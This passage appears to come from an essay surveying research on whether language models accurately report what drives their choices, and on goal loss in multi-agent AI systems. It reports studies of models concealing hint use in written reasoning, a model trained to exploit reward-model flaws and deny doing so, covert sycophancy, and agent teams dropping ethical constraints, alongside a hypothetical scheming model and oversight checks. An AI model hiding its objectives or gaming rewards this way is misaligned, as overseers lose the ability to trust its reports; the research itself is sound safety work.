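The norms do not remove the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person it is meant to help, and the teacher's modules still have different goals. But a role can narrow the question. An AI writing coach can assume the teacher wants to write the book, because she hired it for that, and let her decide whether to write tonight. Negotiating the norms also has risks. Companies that profit from engagement will want a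 say in what makes a good feed, and people who agree that an assistant should respect its user's choices may disagree about whether a choice made at eight o'clock should count for more than one made at noon.

Dividing the work among roles also leaves someone else to settle the conflicts between them. A streaming service and a writing coach can both do their jobs well, one by finding the teacher a series she will love and the other by reminding her about chapter six. If neither has any duty to the other's purpose, she will spend the evening on whichever appeals to her more when she sits down. The norms for a streaming service could forbid it to start the next episode on evenings she has set aside for writing, but whoever writes that norm sides with the part of her that makes plans.

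## Whether language models report the goals that drive their choices

A developer who has decided what an AI system should do for the schoolteacher still has to find out whether the system pursues that goal. The easiest way is to ask it, but a language model's report of its goal may be no more reliable than the teacher's account of her evenings. Researchers can check models more thoroughly than people, though, because they can give a model the same choice thousands of times without it remembering its earlier answers, and they can read and alter its internal activity.

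### The reason a model names

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave models a task much like the one in which people chose between homes. In one version, the model chose which of two drugs would do patients the most good over five years. Each drug was rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence (whether patients keep taking it), safety and durability, and each beat the other on at least one of these. The model answered with a drug and the single most important attribute, for example "A. Safety." Other versions concerned public policies and software. The models came from four fairly small families, and each answered both with and without reasoning first.

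Nobody can see directly which attribute decided a choice, so Freedman and Toni estimated it. For each model and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to the choices in 400 problems:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + *b*₃*d*₃ + *b*₄*d*₄

Here *p* is the probability of choosing drug A, each *d* is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute, and each *b* is the weight that the model seems to give that attribute. The constant *b*₀ measures any general tendency to choose the option labelled A. The weights in the table are invented.

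| Attribute | Weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Adherence | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Safety | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |
| Durability | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

If *b*₀ is zero, the contributions add up to 1.5, which gives drug A a probability of about 0.82. Efficacy contributes most to that prediction, so it counts as the inferred driver of the choice.

On 100 new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they were not naming attributes at random.

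The inferred driver is an estimate, and some mismatches come from the way Freedman and Toni calculated it. In the table, raising the weight on adherence from 0.6 to 0.8 would make adherence the driver, so a small error in one weight can make a correct report count as wrong. Models disagreed with the regression in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps between the two largest contributions, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps. The 61% figure also takes the driver from the choice the regression predicted, so when a model picked the other drug and gave a reason for its own pick, the answer was bound to count as a mismatch. If models always named a reason that favoured the drug they chose, every match fell within the 80.4% of cases that the regression predicted correctly, and agreement in those cases was 61.0/80.4, or about 76%.

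Some reports were nonetheless wrong. In 314 cases where the attribute the model named differed from the one inferred to drive its choice, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the descriptions and asked again. Removing the named attribute still changed the choice 36.0% of the time, but removing the inferred driver, which the model had not mentioned, changed it 59.2% of the time.

They also had the same model score how decisive each attribute was in a new conversation, without asking it to choose. The top-scoring attribute matched the inferred driver 61.3% of the time, so having just made the choice gave a model no visible advantage in explaining it. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding that observers guessed the influences on a judgement as well as the people who made it. The result here is somewhat weaker evidence against self-knowledge, though, because the observer was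 another copy of the same model and would share any knowledge it had of its own weights.

Reasoning before answering brought models' reports closer to the inferred driver on all three topics in three of the four model families. On public policies, agreement between GPT-5-nano's reports and the inferred driver rose from 55% to 75%. Agreement fell in the fourth family, but its reasoning and non-reasoning settings were differently trained versions of the model.

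### Reported costs and the costs behind decisions

A model that makes diagnoses has to weigh false alarms against missed illnesses. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the weight that models reported giving each kind of error with the weight that best explained their decisions. The researchers gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of illness and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision.

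Suppose a model acts as if the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If it gives a patient a 10% chance of illness, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for diagnosing illness, 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model rules it out. Now suppose that, when asked, the model rates a missed illness as ten times as bad as a false alarm. By that rating, the expected penalty for ruling illness out would be 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the model should defer. Yamin and colleagues found that models often exaggerated the penalty for a missed illness in this way.

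The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched each set of costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 |

The fitted costs have an unfair advantage, since the researchers chose them to explain these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas, and a low enough cost of deferring will fit that pattern without revealing much. But the costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking at random among the three options. Describing a particular patient before asking about costs slightly improved the match for two models and worsened it for DeepSeek-R1.

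The penalties implied by the decisions also varied. When Yamin and colleagues showed a model the probability it had given in another conversation, it deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had risen. With high reasoning, GPT-5's decisions then fitted a single set of penalties perfectly. The implied penalties changed even though the model could have worked out the probability from the same description. A developer trying to infer how bad the model considers a missed illness would get different answers from the two sets of decisions.

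Users also could not reliably set the costs by stating them. Models told which costs to apply usually moved towards them, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

### Asking about values in general

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles a model endorses in general with its choices in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each with several specific versions, and made the model choose between two answers every time. They then measured how much the model's rate of following a principle changed between the general and specific questions. The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A change of 0.37 could mean, for example, that a model endorses a principle 90% of the time in general and follows it 53% of the time in particular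 cases.

Some of these changes are not contradictions. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the specific version, the model plays a man called Peter and chooses a partner for him. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the richer woman without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but in the specific version a self-driving car sacrifices two lives, so agreeing to the first does not commit a model to the second.

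Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power. They also had the models respond to 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit by choosing among courses of action that expressed different values. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference is weak evidence that models are less consistent than people.

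The low correlation may arise because actions expressing some values make better advice than actions expressing others, rather than because either group is hypocritical. Someone who cares a lot about pleasure may still not recommend the hedonistic option to a stranger asking about a pension. This would also explain why any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more, and why the models' average choices correlated at 0.99 with the people's average.

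The size of the gap also depends on whether a model may decline to take sides. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and justice, two at a time, and then choose between actions in dilemmas that pitted those values against each other. They ranked the values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

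When models had to choose in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, agreement between their stated rankings and the rankings implied by their choices in the dilemmas varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. When they could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, agreement rose for most models, reaching about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. A forced answer about two values that a model ranks about equally is mostly noise, and letting the model abstain removes it. But when the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, many did so nearly every time, and the rankings from their few definite choices barely agreed with the stated ones or even tended to reverse them.

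A single figure for the gap therefore depends partly on the article's own rules. An answer of "depends" can also be accurate. If an agent's modules have vetoes, forcing it to choose would make it look as if it had a complete ranking. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these answers because they needed a ranking to compare.

They then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions and repeated the dilemmas. This improved the agreement between ranking and choices for only a few models and worsened it for every Claude model, which suggests that the models had not merely been overlooking their principles.

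### Choices that a model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the cases Gu and colleagues used were hypothetical. The self-driving car endangers no one, so the model's answer has no consequences. The objection applies equally to the drugs, the patients and the dilemmas. It is weaker for a model that only gives advice, since such a model only produces answers in real use too. But a model that controls a computer might behave differently when the files it deletes are real.

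Wang and colleagues had 20 models from ten companies choose tasks and then begin them. In one experiment, a model could choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Both kinds required the same amount of writing, but the models were generally more likely to pick the short version when the task was tedious, so a wish to save effort would not explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models.

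In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The average penalty was 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, in which a model avoids having to say something unflattering rather than flattering the user. The models themselves had judged which truths would be unwelcome, and they agreed only moderately on these labels, so another feature of the questions could explain the avoidance.

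Of these behavioural studies, this one has the best claim to measure revealed preferences, but it did not record what the models said they preferred. It therefore doesn't show a gap between reports and behaviour, because a model might readily say that it would rather write metaphors than sort words.

### Two explanations of a wrong report

Language models may be like people in that they can report some of their internal activity but not most of it, and their reports go wrong when the unreportable part influences a choice. Or a report may be just another trained behaviour, in which case a model asked for its reasons produces whatever explanation its training made likely, with no special access to its own workings. Both explanations allow for wrong reports but differ on where correct ones come from, and the behavioural experiments can't settle that.

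A well-known example supports the second explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

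People make this kind of mistake too. The model described the wrong steps but reported the right sum, so the example does not show that it has no access to anything.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which seems like an easier way to learn what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

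The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following an incorrect hint. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so a developer who read only their reasoning would have missed the habit.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected later in 2025 that models could easily use these hints without writing anything down. In its own tests, models nearly always mentioned a clue when using it took complicated reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore be a good guide to work that a model can't do without writing, but a poor guide to simple influences on its choices, which may well include a preference for one option over another.

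Two explanations fit these results. The hint might act through a part of the model that cannot contribute to its reports, or training might have taught the model to write arguments that resemble good solutions, which do not usually cite a leaked answer.

### The part of a model that feeds its reports

Looking inside a model can better separate the two explanations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer adds to a long list of numbers that later layers use. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to that list at one layer affects the chance of the model producing each possible token, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Averaging identifies ideas the model could put into words if the context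 called for them, as well as ones it is about to say.

Each token thus gets a direction in the model's internal activity. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any time. The J-space is the set of states that a small number of them, usually at most 25, can describe. The researchers propose it as a part of the model that may work like the global workspace.

Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues extracted the pattern that represents a concept and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically accounted for 6–7% of the pattern's variance, yet it controlled what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and, before it answered, replaced the pattern for soccer with the pattern for rugby. When they swapped only the parts inside the J-space in tests like this, the new item became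 one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders at the same strength. The remainders' effect disappeared when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Processing outside the J-space can still guide what the model does. In one test, the model read a passage about past events and was asked either to continue it or to say when the events took place. It correctly used the past tense when continuing the passage, but "past" appeared in the J-space only when it was asked about time. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that altering the J-space can also change what the model says without changing what it does. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" there, the model said that a Spanish passage was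 in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it went on writing in Spanish.

These results support the first explanation. They show that reports draw on particular internal states and that other states steer behaviour without affecting the reports. They do not show that 93% of a model's goals are hidden, because variance measures how much of the activity lies in a certain direction, not how much that activity affects a choice. The tests also concerned sports and languages rather than the weight a model gives to safety or cost.

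In another experiment, one closer to goals, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Words such as "honest" now appeared in its J-space in those situations, and removing them undid most of the improvement. If reporting were a separate skill, like explaining addition, practising it should not have changed what the model did. A developer who trains a model's reports may therefore also be training its conduct, for better or worse.

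The critics accept much of this but doubt some of the comparison with brains. Dehaene and Naccache note that a human workspace holds three or four items, while the J-space holds about 25 active concepts, although later analyses grouped these into about six distinct ideas. They also wanted better evidence that a concept enters the J-space either completely or not at all. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. These doubts have little to do with whether reports have their own internal source. Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's workings, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on another open model.

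### Planting a thought and asking about it

If models have some access to their own states, they should notice when a researcher changes one. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the activity that represents a concept, added it while the model was reading something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something before it wrote the concept's name, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1, which did best, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective injection strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

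In a test similar to the trick with the swapped photographs, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to the model's earlier activity, the model tended to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. This suggests that the model compared the word with a record of its earlier state, which is a kind of access. The made-up reason fits the second explanation.

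In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) repeated the injection test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and also got about 20%. The ability nearly disappeared when they asked for the same information in other ways, such as a multiple-choice question. But the model could identify which of four strengths an injection had with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The model seems to have real but narrow access to its internal states, and a developer could not rely on it.

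Gurnee and colleagues' version of the test offers a clue to why. A model usually reported a concept they injected into the J-space but seldom reported one they injected outside it, even at several times the strength. But asking a model about an injected concept is different from asking about a preference that training has spread through the whole model.

### Trained habits and hidden objectives

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples in which it chose risky gambles over safe ones. None of the examples mentioned risk-taking as a trait. When they then asked the model to describe its attitude to risk in one word, it gave answers such as "bold". Models they had trained to write insecure code likewise rated their own code as less secure.

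The new examples contained no such descriptions, so the model cannot have copied them from there. It may have introspected, or training on gambles may have made it act more like a bold character in general, and bold characters describe themselves as bold. In the second case, its report would be correct because the same change affected both its words and its choices, not because the model had examined how it chooses. The difference hardly matters to a developer whose model is honest, but it matters a great deal if the developer or someone else has trained the model to describe itself one way and choose another.

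In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing invented flaws in the reward models that guide training, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others that appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to deny that it had the objective of exploiting such flaws.

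Four teams tried to find out what was wrong with the model without being told. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Asking the model directly revealed little, but the teams and the researchers had other methods. When the model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it listed the flaws that it denied knowing about as an assistant. One would expect this if training had taught only the assistant persona to conceal the flaws, while knowledge of them was not limited to that persona.

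The denial is the clearest case of a report being a trained behaviour. A little training was enough to stop the model from stating its objective, whatever access it had to it. But the objective was still present in a form related to words. Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the J-space of a model trained to please flawed reward models, even when its answers did not reveal that aim. They found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-space of another model, trained to write malicious code. What a model is ready to say can therefore differ from what it does say, and developers may get better evidence of its goals from what it is ready to say.

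### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) also tested models against Nisbett and Wilson's standard of beating an informed outsider's guess. They trained one model to predict how it would itself respond in imagined situations, and a second model on the first one's responses. The first model predicted its own responses more accurately than the second did, although the second had seen the same record of its behaviour. When the researchers changed how the first model behaved, its predictions changed accordingly. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, such as predicting a feature of a short answer.

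Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more acceptable and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave each sentence. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Binder and colleagues trained their models to make predictions and Song and colleagues did not, which may explain the difference. If so, a model can gain some self-knowledge when trained for it, but ordinary training does not necessarily provide it.

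Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o to choose among homes, loans and holidays using random weights for attributes such as price and natural light, without ever telling it the weights. The model then reported the weights fairly accurately. It could not have guessed them from common sense, since a random weight may put natural light far above price. Training the model to report some of its weights accurately also made its reports about other choices more accurate, including choices the researchers had not taught it to make.

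Models seem able to report some of what they are currently representing and some of the habits they have learned. They are worse at reporting the process that led to an answer, and training can improve or suppress any of these reports. For preferences, then, the first explanation is too strong if it suggests that a model can simply read off its goals when asked, as is the second if it says that models have no access to what drives their choices.

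Researchers could test the link more directly by combining the last experiment with the J-space. They would give a model random weights for choosing homes, find the states that influence its report of those weights, and alter those states. If the model then reported a higher weight on natural light and also started choosing brighter homes, its report would be drawing on the goal that drives its choices. If only the report changed, the result would resemble the case where Claude described a Spanish passage as French but continued to write in Spanish.

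## AI agents built from several parts

Many AI agents now consist of several models and ordinary programs, and each part works from its own version of the goal. A language model in such an agent can therefore report its own goal correctly even when the agent as a whole pursues a different one.

### Where a written goal gets lost

Suppose the schoolteacher gives an AI agent a written goal: "Help me finish the book by June, and keep three evenings a week free." A program passes this goal and notes on what has happened so far to a language model, called the planner. The planner writes a plan, divides it into tasks and gives each task to a subagent, often another copy of the same model with different instructions. The subagents use tools such as a calendar or a search engine and send back their results. The program stores the results in the agent's memory, which the planner reads before it writes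 the next plan.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a software team of AI agents. A language model acting as project manager divides a product description into tasks and sends them as tickets to coding agents. The coding agents work on shared files and ask one another to approve their changes.

The teacher's goal can change when the planner passes it to another agent. The planner might tell a scheduling agent to find ten hours a week for writing without mentioning the evenings the teacher wants free. The scheduler then follows its instructions exactly and fills all seven evenings.

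Summaries can also lose part of the goal. An agent that runs for weeks collects more notes than its model can use at once, so it has to select or condense them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe agents in a simulated town in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A language model scores each agent's memories for importance and picks out the relevant ones. After a week of archive research, a remark about free evenings might score low. If each handover or summary independently has a 0.95 probability of keeping the remark, the probability that it survives ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A program that copies the original sentence into every step avoids this loss, although a part that receives the sentence may still give it little weight.

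An agent within a larger system can end up pursuing its own measure of success instead of the system's goal. For example, if the program judges an editing agent by the number of pages it completes, the agent has a reason to produce pages whether or not they improve the book.

The planner also has tendencies from its training. Wang and colleagues found that models avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and a planner with this tendency might never schedule a frank review of chapter six. Anyone who reads the tickets, summaries and checks can find a dropped condition, but a trained tendency is harder to find because it shapes the plan without changing the written goal in memory.

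### The case for goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the term "language agent" for an agent that runs on a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. They argued in 2023 that developers can specify and predict the goals of language agents more easily than those of agents trained by reward alone.

One advantage of a language agent is that nobody has to turn its goal into a formula. Researchers who wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over instead. A language agent can be told to put the red brick on the blue one, and its model can distinguish that from flipping the brick over.

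Language agents also have an advantage in new situations. One agent learned to open chests with keys where there were many chests and few keys. When there were many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. A language agent that knows what keys are for should stop when it has enough. Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, but a developer can tell a language agent which one matters in a single sentence.

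Finally, people can read a language agent's goals and plans. They still can't read most of what happens inside the model that writes the plans, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we predict one another's behaviour without reading neurons.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to illustrate how much this could reduce the risk. Carlsmith gave probabilities of 0.4 that safe advanced systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones, 0.65 that some systems then meet inputs that make them seek power, 0.4 that they permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this is an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would divide the first and third numbers by ten and halve the second, which gives about 0.05%. With more modest reductions, they get 1.9%. These figures reflect their confidence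 in the argument and are not additional evidence for it.

One objection is that the written goal is only one influence on a trained model. The goal affects the plan only through how training has taught the model to respond to it, so a badly chosen training reward can still do damage in the underlying model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an extreme case in which a future model, "GPT-10", has developed its own goals and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves them.

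They reply that the model doesn't know its answers control an agent or how that agent works, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so a long-term scheme would require notes in the agent's memory, where people could find them. Developers could also have an older model check each plan, or let the agent act only if ten copies of its model recommend the same plan.

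Limited memory makes elaborate schemes harder to hide, but the claim that each model is ignorant of its role no longer fits many systems. In Shen and colleagues' organisations, for example, the instructions tell each model its role. A trained tendency also needs no notes, because it can influence every new plan in the same way. Using ten copies protects against random errors. If each independently made a particular mistake 10% of the time, all ten would make it together once in ten billion decisions. But if the copies share a tendency to avoid bad news, all ten can make the same mistake as easily as one.

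When Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their paper on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. A person making a plan can also draw on desires she has never put into words.

Plain language makes goals easier to state and correct, but a written goal may not predict behaviour well. Developers can test how well it does by changing the wording. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which several agents drew on a shared resource. Some refused to reduce their requests, counting on others to do so, and rewriting the agents' instructions helped only partly. The fraction of the resource lost was 1 − (20/*T*)², where *T* is the total the agents requested, so a total of 25 reduced the resource by 36% and a total of 40 by 75%.

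### When a part works against the whole

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. It gives the hypothetical example of an agent that builds houses and starts a subordinate agent that cares only about stairs. The table gives invented scores for three plans.

| Plan | Quality of the stairs | Quality of the house |
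|---|---|---|
| Plain staircase | 6 | 8 |
| Wide staircase that takes over a bedroom | 8 | 5 |
| Marble staircase paid for with the roof money | 10 | 1 |

A weak stair-builder serves the house well because it thinks only of the plain staircase. A more capable one with the same goal finds all three plans and chooses marble, which makes the house worse. Demski and Garrabrant therefore want designs that stay safe even if one part becomes much more capable than the others.

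The main agent could reject the marble staircase if it understood the whole plan. But it delegated the stairs to avoid that work, so it may rely on the subordinate's report. A capable subordinate may then find it easier to convince the main agent that the stairs are good than to build good stairs.

Ideally, the subordinate would care about stairs only as part of a house. Giving it the whole goal would achieve this, but the agent would then contain a second house-builder and save no work. The teacher's planner has a smaller version of this problem. It could tell the scheduler to find ten hours, keep three evenings free, and check with the teacher if it can't do both, without explaining everything else about the book.

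Parts can also conflict with one another. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, between a part's goal and the higher-level goal, from horizontal alignment, between the goals of different parts. For example, the teacher's scheduler and an agent that plans her exercise might both serve her but plan different activities for Tuesday evening.

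Demski and Garrabrant think people may be able to solve these problems for parts they design and for subgoals that an agent sets explicitly. They worry more about parts that emerge from a search. Training is such a search, since it tries many versions of a model and keeps changes that improve a score. If the score rewards making pizza, the search might produce a system that enjoys kneading dough. That system does well as long as kneading leads to pizza, but after training it may no longer do so. Subordinate agents today often receive an explicit subgoal, but the models pursuing it came from training, so both problems can occur together.

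### Planners built over habits

Training may produce a similar division inside a single model, with habits that form early and a planner that forms later. The essay *Value Formation* describes how explicit goals could arise from such habits. In its model, training improves an agent in small steps. Training first produces many simple rules, each favoring certain actions when it detects a particular feature of the world, and then a general planner. Aiming the planner directly at the reward would at first make the agent worse, because it would bypass everything the habits encode. A training process that keeps only immediate improvements therefore won't aim it there.

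The planner studies the habits and infers what they are for. If two habits together keep some third quantity steady, it adopts that quantity as a goal and drops the habits' original targets. In the essay's example, a vain man who loved expensive cars and silk pillows as a boy concludes that he really values status. He can then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. By the same process, an AI system with a habit of caring for people might conclude that it really values something more abstract, of which people are only one instance.

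The result can depend on the order of events. Someone likes pictures of spiders and facts about them, but wants to run when one is near. She lives in a country with few spiders, so she concludes that she likes them. If she later moves somewhere full of spiders, she may decide that she likes them from a distance, or suppress her fear. If she had experienced all three reactions at once, she might have decided only that spiders are interesting but unsettling.

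A commenter who liked the essay doubted several steps in its argument, including the claim that habits lose control to the planner. The commenter thought that habits probably produce the planning machinery and continue to direct it.

In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander also imagines a planner on top of older instincts, but expects a struggle between them. The planner starts out worse than the instincts at most things, so the mind's rule for choosing between them favours the instincts. With more training, the rule should favour the planner more often, but perhaps not in every situation. An AI agent could then plan one thing and do another, much as the teacher does. Alexander says he doesn't know how true this picture is. He expects single-minded AI systems eventually, but thinks weak-willed ones may come first.

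Suppose the rule gives control to whichever part has the better record in a given kind of situation. The instinct succeeds 80% of the time, while the planner starts at 50% and gains one percentage point with each practice run. The planner takes over after 31 runs. In a situation that came up only five times in training, the instinct stays in control. On these assumptions, lapses should be most common where the planner has had little practice.

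Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention an agent that learned to collect shields in a world full of monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters. To compare the two accounts, researchers could add a planner to such an agent and let it discover that the monsters are gone. If *Value Formation* is right, the planner should infer that the shields were for avoiding attacks, and the agent should stop collecting them. If Alexander is right, the agent should leave shields out of its plans but sometimes collect them anyway, and do so less often as the planner gets more practice. If the agent plans to collect shields and does so, that would support the commenter's view that habits direct the planner. To test whether order matters, researchers could give copies of the agent the same habits, show them the same situations in different orders, and compare their final goals.

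### Collective results that no agent was assigned

Subordinate language models are less single-minded than the imaginary stair-builder, because developers train each one to follow general standards of conduct. Shen and colleagues tested whether a team of such models behaves at least as well as one alone, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with those standards.

The researchers based ten consultancy tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies, such as a lender that paid $355 million over discriminatory loans. A client asked for a plan to raise profits or cut costs. Models with roles such as research director or cost analyst then emailed one another and produced a proposal. For comparison, a single copy of the model received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion on its own. Other models graded the proposals on business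 value and on how well they followed principles the researchers had adapted from Claude's published constitution.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher than the single model on business value and lower on conduct. The single model scored 2.92 points higher on a conduct scale from 1 to 7. It refused requests more often, and refusals got perfect conduct scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. The single model scored 6.53 and the organisation 3.41 on a request to expand a social media service, and 5.16 and 3.42 on a request to sell more painkillers. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their origin also found a gap in the single model's favour.

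The other two tasks used software teams, whose programs the researchers ran on new data. In one, a team had to build a news recommender that maximised views, although false stories tended to attract more views. In the other, a team had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Here too, organisations on average did better on the business measure and worse on the ethical one.

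No agent had instructions to ignore the standards. According to Shen and colleagues, agents concentrated on their own small problems and overlooked constraints on the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. When an agent in the consultancy refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it and carried on, so the final proposal came from those that had agreed. In effect, the way the organisation combined its members' work gave business more weight than the same model did when working alone.

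The researchers chose tasks in which the goals conflict, and they claim only that realistic cases like this exist, not that every model behaves this way. The result is still strong evidence that a developer can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one member. Unlike in the stair-builder's case, the problem was that constraints were lost, not that a part pursued its own goal against the whole.

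*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a simpler experiment, in which 24 copies of a model played a naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five games but no information about the larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15, although the agents weren't asked to find a common letter and the group wasn't rewarded for finding one. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

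Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no detectable preference on their first move. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, such as M and Q. Agents almost always repeated their letter after a match (99.4% of the time in one case) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). In the third game, agents chose M with probability 0.848 after one pattern of two mismatches, but chose Q with probability only 0.451 after the same pattern with the letters exchanged. Small differences like this led to more matches on one letter, which made agents choose it more often.

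The bias therefore came from how individual agents responded to experience, which a test of their first choice could not detect. A developer who tests each agent only at the start of a conversation could miss such a bias. The researchers also found that a large enough minority that always used the other letter could change the whole group's convention, and that replacing a favoured letter took a larger minority.

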